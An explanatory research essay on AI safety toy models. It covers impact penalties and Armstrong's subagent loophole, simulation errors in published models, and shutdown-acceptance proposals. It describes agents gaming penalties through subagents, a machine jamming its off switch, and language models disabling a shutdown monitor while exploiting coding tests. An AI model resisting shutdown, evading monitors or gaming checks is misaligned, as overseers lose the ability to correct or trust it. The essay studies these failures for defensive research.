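An agent could exploit this loophole without a second robot. If it could disable its own ability to turn, it could walk straight past the red button without being penalized, because it could no longer step onto the button. The penalty depends on what the agent could do next, so the agent can lower it by ruling out some of its own future actions.

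Armstrong's example is a counterexample on paper, like the coin and the arm. It refutes the claim that such a penalty always stops an agent from achieving its goals by gaining power, but it gives little evidence of how often a real system would find a similar plan. With many auxiliary rewards, a subagent would have to satisfy many conditions at once. Armstrong replied that a human had already found ways to do this in some cases, and that a more intelligent agent with more possible actions could be expected to do better.

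### When building the subagent costs something

In a comment on an earlier post in the series, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna objected that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses all delayed effects, not just those of subagents. With rollouts, the agent can build a subagent without penalty only if the subagent never earns any auxiliary reward. Designers could prevent this by choosing rewards that the subagent can't avoid earning. Krakovna's example was a reward for reaching any state other than the one just before the subagent's creation. The agent would then be penalized for building a subagent and waiting, because the world would change, whereas it would have stayed the same if the agent had built nothing and waited.

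The size of this reward matters, though. Suppose it comes only once, like the reward for a button, and γ is again 0.9. Without a subagent, the agent could still reach a different state in one step, so the reward is worth 0.9 to it. With an active subagent, the reward is worth at most 1. The difference is at most 0.1, and an ordinary step also makes a difference of 0.1 because it changes the state too, so this reward alone can't make the penalty for building a subagent larger than the penalty for taking a step.

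Armstrong replied that, in general, a penalty on building the subagent isn't enough, because the designers want the agent to do something and will set the penalty's weight low enough to allow that. The penalty for building the subagent has to be larger than the penalties for the safe ways of doing the task, and a subagent can control the auxiliary rewards much more finely than ordinary actions can. If the one-way door is removed from the button world, for example, the winding corridor carries a penalty near its end, while the subagent's route still carries none. Designers who start with a very high weight and lower it until the agent becomes useful, as Turner and colleagues suggest, would see the agent build a subagent before they saw it do the task safely.

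Armstrong also objected that Krakovna's fix would require a definition of a subagent, which might be impossible. Krakovna answered that the designers only need to identify the state before the subagent is created. That seems right for this reward, but it doesn't settle the question of size. Krakovna agreed that the comparison with not building the subagent matters, and added a reason why building one might benefit the agent. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes, so a stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes every turn of the wheel. Once a subagent is driving, the agent itself always chooses to wait, so it no longer incurs these penalties.

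One reader of the illustrated post suggested removing the comparison with inaction, but saw that the agent would then have a reason to stop *people* from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals, because the formula doesn't distinguish people from subagents. Turner instead tried penalizing the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal, which should make a powerful subagent raise the penalty. Armstrong found a way around this too. The agent programs the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn if the agent finishes building on schedule, but not if it finishes a turn late. Continuing to build then leaves the agent no better off than pausing, so the measured difference is zero.

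A reply to *Appendix*, Armstrong's first version of the example, points out that Armstrong had widened the set of actions by letting the agent program other robots and make requests of them. The reply accepts this change as valid. It is the same kind of change as adding ruin to the list of outcomes for Harms's formula, and it is fair for the same reason, since people want to use these penalties on agents that can build things.

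### Larger worlds

Turner argued in the discussion of the illustrated post that simple penalties already worked in complex environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many living neighbors it has and small disturbances can spread chaotically. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds. The agent earns reward by creating gray cells in marked places or removing red ones, and a hidden score measures how much it disturbs existing green patterns.

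Random rewards for every state would have been too hard to learn in worlds this large. The agent instead moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the world into one number. That number served as the only auxiliary reward. The results below compare AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
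|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Create gray cells, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Create gray cells, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | similar | about 75% |

A simpler penalty, for any difference from the starting state, produced fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without random changes. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. The starting-state baseline had failed in the Sushi world because the world changed on its own, so the small test had revealed a problem that also appeared in the large one.

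In the 2019 worlds, adding auxiliary rewards reduced side effects without hurting task performance. That finding didn't carry over to SafeLife either, where going from one auxiliary reward to eight cut the average task reward from 30.9 to 0.2, which surprised Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli. The results were also sensitive to the penalty's weight. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 reduced the side-effect score from 2.19 to 0.34 but lowered the task reward to 3.2, and at a weight of 5 the agent stopped moving.

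These results answer the worry that AUP would need a huge number of auxiliary rewards in a big world, or that any useful penalty weight would keep the agent from doing anything. They have almost no bearing on Armstrong's objection. A SafeLife agent can move, wait, and create or destroy a living cell next to it, but it has no action for building another agent. It might in principle assemble a machine from living cells, since the Game of Life can carry out any computation on an infinite grid, but SafeLife's grids are finite, and a learner would practically never find such a machine by chance in five million steps. The experiments also used the one-step comparison, which had failed to protect the off switch in 2019. The hidden score counted only damage to green cells.

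Armstrong's button world would be a better place to test the objection by computer. It is small enough for an exact planner if the programmer limits the subagent to a short list of programs. A run would show whether the hand calculation omits any penalty, and for which auxiliary rewards the agent scores lower by building the subagent than by taking the winding corridor.

### Later versions of the penalty

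Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. On its own, this reward can again give the agent a reason to interfere with events around it, as in the Sushi world. They therefore add a default policy, such as doing nothing, and leave out any future task that the agent could not complete after following that policy. They show that, in worlds without randomness, this removes the incentive to interfere.

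*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) returns to the small gridworlds and varies the hidden score. One version gives 1 for reaching the goal and deducts 2 for the side effect. Another reverses every sign, so the designers want the supposed side effect. An agent that does well on both has kept its options open, which is closer to AUP's aim than avoiding one particular accident. The paper uses gridworlds because exact solvers can handle them, while SafeLife is far too large for those solvers.

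*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP but replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts during operation, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. It also allows arbitrary scoring functions in place of the auxiliary values. Adjusting the weight this way could remove the need to tune it against a hidden score, though the guarantees apply only to measured violations and don't cover a plan that the scoring function fails to detect.

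*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) still uses five of the 2017 worlds to test agents, including the one with the box. The agents receive a written description of the grid and its rules that doesn't mention safety or the hidden score, so they have to learn from experience what is dangerous. The paper adds five realistic text scenarios, such as a database migration, that pose the same problems.

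*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that the futures protected by AUP and the future-task reward are "the agent's own options". Its alternative first constrains harm to the recipient of the AI's care, and only then considers other objectives. This constraint doesn't depend on the agent's own abilities, so it lacks the dependence that Armstrong's subagent exploits, but it requires the designers to specify whom the agent must not harm and what counts as harm.

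## Finding out when the simulation itself is wrong

Krakovna's and Turner's teams got conflicting results in the off-switch world, but both published their penalty weights, so a reader can see that the weights probably caused the conflict. A faulty simulation is often harder to spot because it runs without crashing and produces plausible numbers that match what its author expected. Most of the cases below come from models of scientific communities and social norms, which other researchers have rebuilt and checked, but the same faults could occur in a simulated car factory or gridworld.

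### When the code departs from the description

In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) asked whether scientists make more progress as a group if they choose their research in different ways. Each square of their simulation's 101-by-101 grid is an approach to a research topic, and the square's height is the significance of what that approach would reveal. Two hills rise from a flat plain, and simulated scientists search for the peaks. "Controls" climb when they can and ignore everyone else. "Followers" prefer squares that somebody has already visited, and "mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that even a small step toward a mixture of these strategies "massively boosts the productivity" of the community.

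Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, compared the published results for groups of ten controls with the results for two cruder strategies:

| Strategy | Groups that found both peaks | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Controls, as published | 95% | 6,075 |
| Walk in a straight line and ignore the hills | 99.8% | 1,855 |
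| Step at random, then climb any hill | 98.9% | 249 |

The controls took three times as long as scientists who ignored significance and 24 times as long as random walkers. The random walkers had one unfair advantage, because they could see which way was uphill, but that can't explain so large a gap.

The original code did explain it. According to the paper, a control on flat ground keeps walking and changes direction in 2 percent of its steps. In the code, the control stands still 98 percent of the time and steps in a random direction the other 2 percent.

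The followers had a different fault, caused by a single wrong character. A follower was supposed to move to a visited square only if that square was more significant than its own, but the code also allowed moves to equally significant squares (`>=` instead of `>`). All squares on the plain are equally significant, so after a lone follower steps onto a new square, it detects its own visit to the previous square and steps back. It then moves back and forth between the two squares forever.

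The published results contained a hint of this. Groups of 200 followers found both peaks only 12 percent of the time, but when they did, they took 56 steps on average. A poor search strategy should usually be slow when it succeeds. These followers were fast because only those that happened to start next to a hill made any progress.

Weisberg and Muldoon had argued that mixed communities do better because mavericks help followers get unstuck. Alexander and colleagues corrected the follower rule and counted each group's discoveries separately. On their own, 100 followers explored 23 percent of the significant squares in 1,000 steps. With 50 mavericks added, the followers explored 21 percent. The community as a whole did better only because the mavericks made discoveries of their own.

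An independent reimplementation is the natural check for this kind of fault, because a second programmer working only from the published description is unlikely to type the same wrong character. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* reports reproducing Weisberg and Muldoon's results in another programming language, and concludes that the computation was correct in that sense. But a new program that copies the original program's rules also copies their faults, so matching results don't show that either program does what the published description says. The same study found that small changes to the agents' rules can change the results considerably, which is a problem even for a program without bugs.

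The faults don't show that Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusion was false. *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma, 2015) presents a different landscape model in which communities do benefit, with one restriction, from having some scientists explore and others follow.

### Runs that stop too early

Axelrod, in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), simulated a society without a central authority to find out what keeps people from breaking its rules. Each of 20 agents gets a chance to break a rule, which gains it 3 points and makes every other agent lose 1. The chance that each agent sees the offense is a random number between 0 and 1, which the offender knows in advance. An agent offends if its "boldness" is higher than that number. An agent's "vengefulness" is the probability that it punishes an offense it sees. The offender loses 9 points for each punishment, and the punisher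 loses 2. After four rounds, the most successful agents leave two copies of themselves and the least successful leave none. The copies occasionally mutate at random.

Because punishing lowers an agent's own score, agents tend to stop doing it, and the rule collapses. Axelrod then also let agents punish anyone who saw an offense and didn't punish it. The rule became established in all five runs of 100 generations each.

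In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt Axelrod's model and ran it 1,000 times for a million generations each. After 100 generations, the rule was almost always in force, as Axelrod had found, but by the end it had usually collapsed.

The collapse begins once the rule has succeeded in lowering boldness, because agents then offend only when they are very unlikely to be seen. Suppose an agent has a boldness of 1/7, the lowest value above zero. A particular bystander sees its offense one time in 14 on average, and a particular third agent catches that bystander failing to punish the offense one time in 147. Agents that don't punish are therefore rarely punished themselves, and vengefulness can drift downward for many generations without consequences. If a bold mutant appears when vengefulness is low, nobody stops it, and its descendants take over.

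Five successful runs are weak evidence even about the first 100 generations. If the rule failed to take hold in 45 percent of such runs, five successes in a row would still happen 5 percent of the time. For 1,000 successes in a row to be that unlikely, the failure rate would need to be only 0.3 percent. But no number of 100-generation runs can show what happens in generation 10,000. A simulation of an AI can also miss behavior by ending too early. The two-step machine jams its off switch to protect its second step of work, so if the simulation ended after one step, the machine would leave the switch alone.

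Other changes besides longer runs reversed Axelrod's result. Galan and Izquierdo divided two penalties by ten, the one for punishing a non-punisher and the one for being punished as a non-punisher, on the grounds that people rarely scold a colleague for failing to scold a latecomer. The rule then collapsed quickly. It also collapsed more readily under three other ways of choosing which agents reproduce, all of which fit Axelrod's general idea that successful behavior spreads. But raising the reward for an offense from 3 to 10 made the rule hold in almost every run, because agents then offended often enough that those who failed to punish got caught.

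Galan and Izquierdo stress that their analysis needed computing power Axelrod didn't have in 1986. Their reimplementation also had to fill a gap in the published description. Agents reproduce twice if they score at least one standard deviation above average. But if nobody offends, everyone scores zero, the standard deviation is zero, and every agent meets that condition exactly. Galan and Izquierdo copied everyone twice and removed half the copies at random. They warned in a footnote that another choice could alter the long-term results.

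*An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2010) copied each agent once in this situation. The rule then collapsed in 13 percent of 1,000 runs, compared with nearly 70 percent in Galan and Izquierdo's version. Their version removes half of the copies at random, which can shift average vengefulness a lot in a single generation, while copying each agent once changes it only through mutation. Both programs are fair readings of Axelrod's description, so the difference in results comes from an ambiguity in the description. When two reimplementations of a safety argument disagree like this, the argument is probably missing an assumption.

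### Results that hold only in a narrow range

In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) reported that a group of scientists can be more reliable if its members know less about each other's results. In the model, each scientist chooses between a familiar treatment that works half of the time and a new one that, unknown to them, is slightly better. In each round, they try the treatment they prefer, share the results with their neighbors and update their beliefs. If an unlucky batch of results convinces everyone that the new treatment is worse, nobody tries it again and the group never learns that it is better. In a ring, where each scientist hears from only two others, misleading results spread slowly, so somebody is more likely to keep trying the new treatment.

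The new treatment's success rate in these simulations was 0.501, compared with 0.5 for the old one. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the new treatment's success rate, the number of scientists and the number of trials per round, with at least 10,000 runs for each combination. In groups of ten scientists who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than 2 percentage points when the new treatment's success rate was 0.51, and it disappeared at 0.525.

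If the better treatment has a success rate of 0.501, 1,000 trials of it produce fewer than 500 successes about 46 percent of the time, which makes it look worse than the old one. At a rate of 0.525, this happens only about 5 percent of the time, so there are far fewer misleading results for the ring to keep from spreading.

Larger groups also gain little from the ring. With 100 scientists and a success rate of 0.501, scientists in a ring found the truth every time, while those in a group where everyone hears from everyone found it 99.12 percent of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

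Zollman wrote that the ranking of the networks stays the same for any setting of the parameters. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw it reverse, so this may be true, but the choice of network made no detectable difference over most of the range they tested. A claim that one design is "always at least as good" can hold throughout a parameter sweep (runs that cover many combinations of settings) even if the design hardly ever helps. The prediction should therefore include the size of the effect.

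A sweep covers only the numbers that somebody thought to vary, and a planner is similarly limited to the actions it was given. Holtman's corrected agent, for example, passed a sweep over lobbying power but would have failed one over the number of cars it builds while lobbying.

### When the equations fix the answer

Sometimes an equation's form determines its result almost regardless of the inputs. One well-documented example comes from a forecast rather than a safety argument. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying program estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. *AI 2027* presented 2027 as a plausible date, not as a median forecast.

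One version of the forecast extends a trend in time horizons measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, that it can complete with a given success rate, here 80 percent. The program started from a horizon of 15 minutes. In roughly 40 percent of simulated futures, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before. The number of months needed for *n* doublings is then

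4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

This can never exceed 45, however many doublings there are. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, pointed out that the horizon therefore becomes infinite after a fixed time, whatever its starting value. The table shows how many months it takes to reach ten working years of 2,000 hours each, which is roughly the threshold that one of the forecasters used:

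| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 | 37 |
| 1 second | 117 | 42 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 | 45 |

Cutting an AI's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds makes it 60 billion times shorter. This delays the superhuman coder by more than 13 years if the doubling time is constant, but by eight months if the doublings accelerate. A Reddit user had tried 15 nanoseconds in the actual program, which mixed several curves. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

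Changing the inputs doesn't always reveal a problem like this. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its writer had earlier set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero because it looked suspicious, but hadn't noticed how strange the curve was. The original program also never varied the 10 percent. At 5 percent, an AI that starts at 15 minutes needs 51 months to reach the threshold, and at 20 percent it needs 22.

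Varying the structure means replacing the curve itself. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months by then. Across six curves, each with some argument for it, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

Running the program backward exposed another fault. It implied that AI was already making AI research more than 50 percent faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated a gain of 3 to 30 percent. The code also differed from its description. The write-up fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the program used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the write-up did list those dates.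 A graph the team had shared publicly as its prediction didn't come from the program either.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied within hours, agreed to fix the graph and several unclear passages, and announced a $500 payment to titotal for finding mistakes. A longer reply from December 2025, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, confirms that a bug caused much of the trouble with the backward run. Fixing that bug alone moved Lifland's median date by nine months. That fix and other corrections, including some from another critic, moved the median for this version of the forecast from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent.

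But the reply defends the accelerating curve and says the original forecast should have given it more weight. It mainly argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. If such an AI is possible with finite computing power and progress, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. titotal doubts that an infinite horizon makes sense, since a person with enough time could accomplish an enormous amount. Even if the forecasters are right, their argument supports acceleration at some point, not doublings that each take 10 percent less time than the last from the start. Even a reasonable structural assumption can produce a date that looks as if it came from the data.

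The two sides also disagree about what to do with a model this uncertain. titotal objects to people basing life decisions on it and recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters agree that plans should be robust, but argue that people have to act on some view of the future and that a flawed explicit model is better than intuition alone. Publishing the code helped because it made the bug possible to find. The team has continued to revise its forecasts, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines and a noticeably better model and evidence base.

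The same fault can easily occur in a toy world built to test a safety argument. If a programmer gives the agent a penalty for touching its off switch that is larger than anything it could gain, the agent will leave the switch alone at every discount factor and every chance of shutdown. A sweep over those two parameters would look like strong support for the design, even though the penalty alone guaranteed the result.

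### Programs written to show a feared behavior

Some researchers build a toy world because they expect an agent to misbehave in it. This is a good way to find a counterexample, and the result doesn't need to be common. Rosenstock and colleagues give an example from the philosophy of language. W. V. Quine argued that words can't acquire meaning unless people already share some linguistic convention. Brian Skyrms built models in which simple learners develop meaningful signals without one, and even a rare success is enough to answer Quine.

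Such a demonstration can't be used to test how likely the behavior is, because the programmer chose a world where the behavior occurs. Rosenstock and colleagues place Zollman's model between these two uses. It points to something that might happen in real scientific communities and is therefore worth investigating. How seriously to take it depends on how widely the effect holds, or on whether real communities resemble the settings where it does.

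The two-step machine shows this difference. Its jamming refutes the claim that a machine needs an explicit penalty for shutdown before it will resist being switched off. How common jamming is depends on which worlds are counted. In the 440 worlds from the first section, where the cost of jamming goes up to 4, a machine that gets nothing for being off prefers jamming in 192, or 44 percent. If the costs go up to 40 in the same small steps, there are 4,400 worlds, and the machine still prefers jamming in only 192. The share falls to about 4 percent, although the machine is the same.

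Even a thorough sweep doesn't show how likely the behavior is in reality, because that depends on which simulated worlds are realistic. But it does show where the behavior begins. The machine jams the switch whenever the cost is less than 3.6 times the chance of shutdown, and people can compare that condition with a real system.

The programmer can also remove the supposed cause and run the program again. If the machine still jams its switch when the chance of shutdown is zero, the original explanation is wrong, and the programmer has probably rewarded jamming by accident. Without this comparison, a programmer may demonstrate a real failure but misidentify its cause.

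### Simulators written by AI

A language model can write a simulator like the ones above in a few minutes, which makes it easier to check an argument but also easier to produce a faulty check. Galan and Izquierdo distinguish errors that come from arbitrary assumptions, from translating a prose description into code, and from the way a computer runs the code, such as rounding. A language model that turns an argument into a program does the translation and has to make many of the assumptions.

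Two cases from 2025 and 2026 show how this can go wrong, although neither involves a simulator. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a counterexample search for the natural latents theorem and set the tolerance too large. In the other, part of OpenAI's Lean code doesn't state the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. In both cases, the code worked but checked a slightly different claim from the one a reader would care about. These cases don't provide an error rate for AI-written simulators, but a simulator has the same weakness and no proof checker to catch even the logical errors.

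Having one model write both the argument and its test is particularly risky. In the claim about the off switch, for example, "exactly as much" has two meanings, and one leads to the coin and the arm. If a model assumes the other meaning when it writes the argument, it will probably assume it again when it writes the program. The result then matches the argument, and nobody notices that the program never tested the meaning that causes trouble.

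Suppose a writer misreads a certain sentence 10 percent of the time. Two writers working independently will both misread it 1 percent of the time, and any other misreading will show up as a disagreement between the argument and the program. A single writer who carries the same reading over from the argument to the program will get both wrong 10 percent of the time, with no disagreement to reveal the error. Two different language models will probably fall somewhere in between, because they have learned from much of the same text. In a new conversation, the same model can't see the earlier code, but it may still repeat the earlier misreading.

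A model that has just argued for a design and is then asked to confirm it by simulation can treat a failed run as a bug and adjust the toy world until the agent behaves as intended. People do this too. It is safer to have the second writer look for a failure, and to keep a record of every version of the world, not just the last.

These checks work for simulators written by people or by AI, and the first few don't require reading the code:

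1. **Compare the agent with a cruder one.** If random moves do better than a strategy that uses more information, something is probably wrong.
2. **Enter an absurd value.** If a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds barely changes the answer, the structure has fixed it.
3. **Run a design that is known to fail,** as Holtman did, and plant an error on purpose, such as `>=` in place of `>`. If the tests still pass, they are too weak.
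4. **Run it longer and more often,** and report how many runs failed, not just a typical one.
5. **Vary the numbers and then the rules,** including how the program breaks ties, what actions the agent has and what shape each curve takes.
6. **Remove the supposed cause.** The behavior should disappear.
7. **Recompute surprising results exactly** before blaming them on rounding, since some of them are real counterexamples.
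8. **Have somebody else rebuild the simulator from the written claim alone.** If a language model wrote the first version, a person should at least work out the smallest case by hand.

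## Checking toy results against trained models

Holtman's critic doubted that results about an agent with a known reward function would carry over to trained neural networks. Researchers have since trained networks using two other proposals for agents that accept shutdown, and measured how often ordinary language models stop when told to.

### Paying an agent for a prediction

*Corrigibility Transformation* begins by letting an agent refuse any shutdown or change of goal for free. An agent that can do this has no reason to pay for a jammed off switch. The next step is to reward the agent as if it had refused, whether or not it did, and to add a bonus for accepting:

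R(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, reject) + δ · i

Here Q(s, a, reject) is the total reward the agent could expect under its original goal if it took action a in state s, refused any update sent in the meantime and kept pursuing that goal. The number i is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them, and δ is the bonus. The agent's discount factor is zero, so it maximizes only what it receives at the current step and gains nothing from keeping its goal for later.

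For the two-step machine, working while refusing shutdown is worth 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6, jamming the switch is worth 6.6, and working while accepting shutdown is worth 5.8. The original machine would therefore work and refuse shutdown. After the transformation, working while accepting shutdown is worth 7.6 + δ, more than any other option.

The paper proves that this transformation makes an agent corrigible for every goal that doesn't include preventing updates as an end in itself. It also proves that the agent loses no performance before an update arrives, if the world responds the same way whatever the agent's goal. Holtman's proof needed a similar assumption, and a device that reads the agent's memory would violate both. The transformation also doesn't remove the incentive to tamper when tampering brings a large enough direct benefit. If jamming the switch raised the machine's first-step earnings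 to 5, jamming would be worth 8.6 and the transformed machine would do it.

### Two shutdown tiles

In the paper's first experiment, an agent crosses a gridworld to reach a goal worth 32. Two tiles on the way each have a 90 percent chance of shutting the agent down, and each tile has a button that disables the tile. One tile is the designated channel for shutdown, and most of the agents can also ignore its signal without penalty. The agent should disable only the other tile and accept shutdown from the designated one.

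Each agent is a neural network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. It chooses a direction and whether to accept shutdown, and a second output predicts reward. Training began with 512 example runs in which the agent always refused shutdown, followed by 1,024 episodes of trial and error. The experiment compared five designs, with 64 training runs each:

| Design | Accepts shutdown, both tiles on | Accepts shutdown, only designated tile on | Reaches goal, only other tile on | Reaches goal, both tiles off |
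|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 8% | 98% | 100% |
| Bonus of 2 for accepting | 6% | 8% | 97% | 98% |
| Bonus of 128 for accepting | 9% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 2% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

Since the designated tile sends its signal only 90 percent of the time, the transformed agents did about as well as possible. The agents that could not refuse behaved much like the two-step machine. When only the designated tile was on, they pressed its button in 80 percent of runs, while the agents that could ignore the signal never pressed it.

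But these agents also reached the goal in only 62.5 percent of runs when the designated tile was off and the other tile was on. *Corrigibility Transformation* does not explain this. When only the designated tile was on, 45 of the 64 agents reached the goal and one accepted shutdown. Nothing else in the grid shuts agents down, so the other 18 presumably wandered or got stuck. These agents also had more to learn, because they had to disable either tile whenever it was on. The low score therefore probably reflects incomplete training rather than an incentive to avoid the goal.

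The bonus of 128 also shows why incentives and training need separate tests. It is four times the reward for reaching the goal, so an exact planner would accept shutdown. If no signal came, the planner would keep stepping back onto the tile until one did. The trained agents accepted shutdown in only 9 percent of runs, perhaps because the example runs had taught them to refuse. Their failure is not evidence that a large bonus creates the wrong incentive in this grid, though such a bonus may do so elsewhere by making an agent seek shutdown.

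In a second gridworld, agents pick fruit, and picking certain supervised fruit usually triggers a change of goal. Where fruit was plentiful, agents accepted 96 percent of updates with the large bonus and 98 percent with the transformation. Where fruit was scarce, the figures were 74 and 95 percent. Agents unable to refuse updates mostly avoided the supervised fruit, picking 0.33 per run where fruit was plentiful, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents. The paper attributes their poor result in this world to that avoidance.

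A revised version from August 2026 adds an experiment on three language models. Each model received 64 coding tasks that it could complete only by exploiting the tests, along with a warning that a monitor would shut it down if it planned to do so. When the models were able to disable the monitor, they did in 73 percent of cases. A prompt describing the transformed goal cut this to 1 percent, although the models still exploited the tests about as often.

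However, that prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". A model that simply follows instructions would give the same result. A fourth prompt that only forbade disabling the monitor would show whether the rest of the wording matters. Training a model on the transformed reward would test the construction more directly.

### Agents that choose at random

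In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) try to train agents that don't care when people shut them down. Such an agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition known as POST. A trajectory is everything an agent does and experiences until shutdown. Preferences are defined by behavior, so an agent that prefers one option always chooses it, and an agent without a preference chooses at random.

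The gridworlds contain coins and a button that delays shutdown. In the main example, the agent has four moves and can reach a coin worth 2. If it presses the button, it gets four more moves and can reach a coin worth 3. An ordinary learner presses the button almost every time.

To change this, Thornley and colleagues have the agent play the same grid 64 times in a row, without knowing which round it is in or what it did before. In round i, its reward for a coin of value c is

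λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the highest coin total available at the chosen length. The constant λ is 0.9, so the reward for a length shrinks as the agent repeats it. An agent that always collects the highest coin total for its chosen length earns about 18.8 over 64 rounds if it presses the button every time, and about 66.9 on average if it presses with probability one half.

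The researchers measure two things:

- **Neutrality** is the entropy of the choice of length. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length.
- **Usefulness** is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy under this reward function scores as high as possible on both. After 131,072 rounds, the trained agents came close, pressing the button about half of the time and collecting the right coin in either case. The agents also learned to be useful about as quickly as ordinary learners, which the researchers take as evidence that the "shutdownability tax" is small.

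This measure of usefulness does not penalize the agents for taking the smaller coin half of the time, although they collect an average of 2.5 instead of 3 as a result. Thornley and colleagues chose the measure deliberately, since an agent that always took the larger coin would prefer a later shutdown.

Designers may not know m in a complicated task, so Thornley and colleagues tried leaving it out while varying one coin's value from a hundredth to a hundred times the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. But an agent with a neutrality of 0.5 can still choose the same length 89 percent of the time.

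These learners stored a separate set of probabilities for every situation in a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 variants of designs not used in training. With two training algorithms, the networks scored 0.74 and 0.75 on usefulness, 11 and 18 percent higher than networks trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random reduced overfitting. Neutrality was 0.75 and 0.77, well short of the theorem's maximum of 1. The theorem describes optimal policies, so the gap comes from the training and how well it generalizes to new grids.

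They also fine-tuned a language model on written descriptions of such grids, with five possible answers per description. The model learned to divide its answers between the best short plan and the best long plan, and scored 1.0 on usefulness and 0.96 on neutrality. However, a model's answers about an agent in a described grid are weak evidence of how it would treat its own shutdown during a real task.

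### From random choice to leaving the switch alone

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent trained to choose at random when it will shut down would never give anything up to change the probability of shutdown at each moment. That would be like flipping a coin to decide and then paying to bias it, and training would probably remove such a wasteful habit. This is their reply to the worry that the agent might resist shutdown half of the time, since they say actions in the real world usually change only these probabilities. They call the argument somewhat speculative and propose testing it in gridworlds where buttons work only some of the time.

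Elliott Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) develops the theory. As Cullen and colleagues summarize it, POST and some further conditions imply a rule for comparing two options that could lead to the same set of lengths. The agent adds up the utility it expects at each length, ignoring how likely each length is, and chooses the option with the higher sum.

Suppose jamming the two-step machine's switch cuts the chance of shutdown from 50 percent to 1 percent. Working is worth 4 if shutdown comes early and 7.6 if it doesn't, while jamming is worth 3 and 6.6. Working has the higher sum, 11.6 against 9.6, so a machine that follows the rule works normally. A machine that maximized expected utility would jam the switch, because jamming has an expected utility of 6.56 and working has 5.8. If jamming made shutdown impossible, the rule would not cover the choice, because the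 two options would no longer have the same possible lengths.

*Corrigibility Transformation* objects that very unlikely events can dominate such a sum. For example, one plan might be worth 10 if the agent runs to the end and 0 if people shut it down early, while another is worth 6 and 5 in the same two cases. The rule favors the second plan, 11 to 10, even if the chance of early shutdown is one in a million. Designers could give early shutdown less weight, but that weight would have to stay the same when the real probabilities change, so the objection seems serious for any agent that does many kinds of work.

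*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues more broadly that solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high safety tax by reducing performance. Thornley and colleagues found a small tax, but this doesn't refute the claim, because they measured how long agents take to learn the task, not how good their decisions are afterward.

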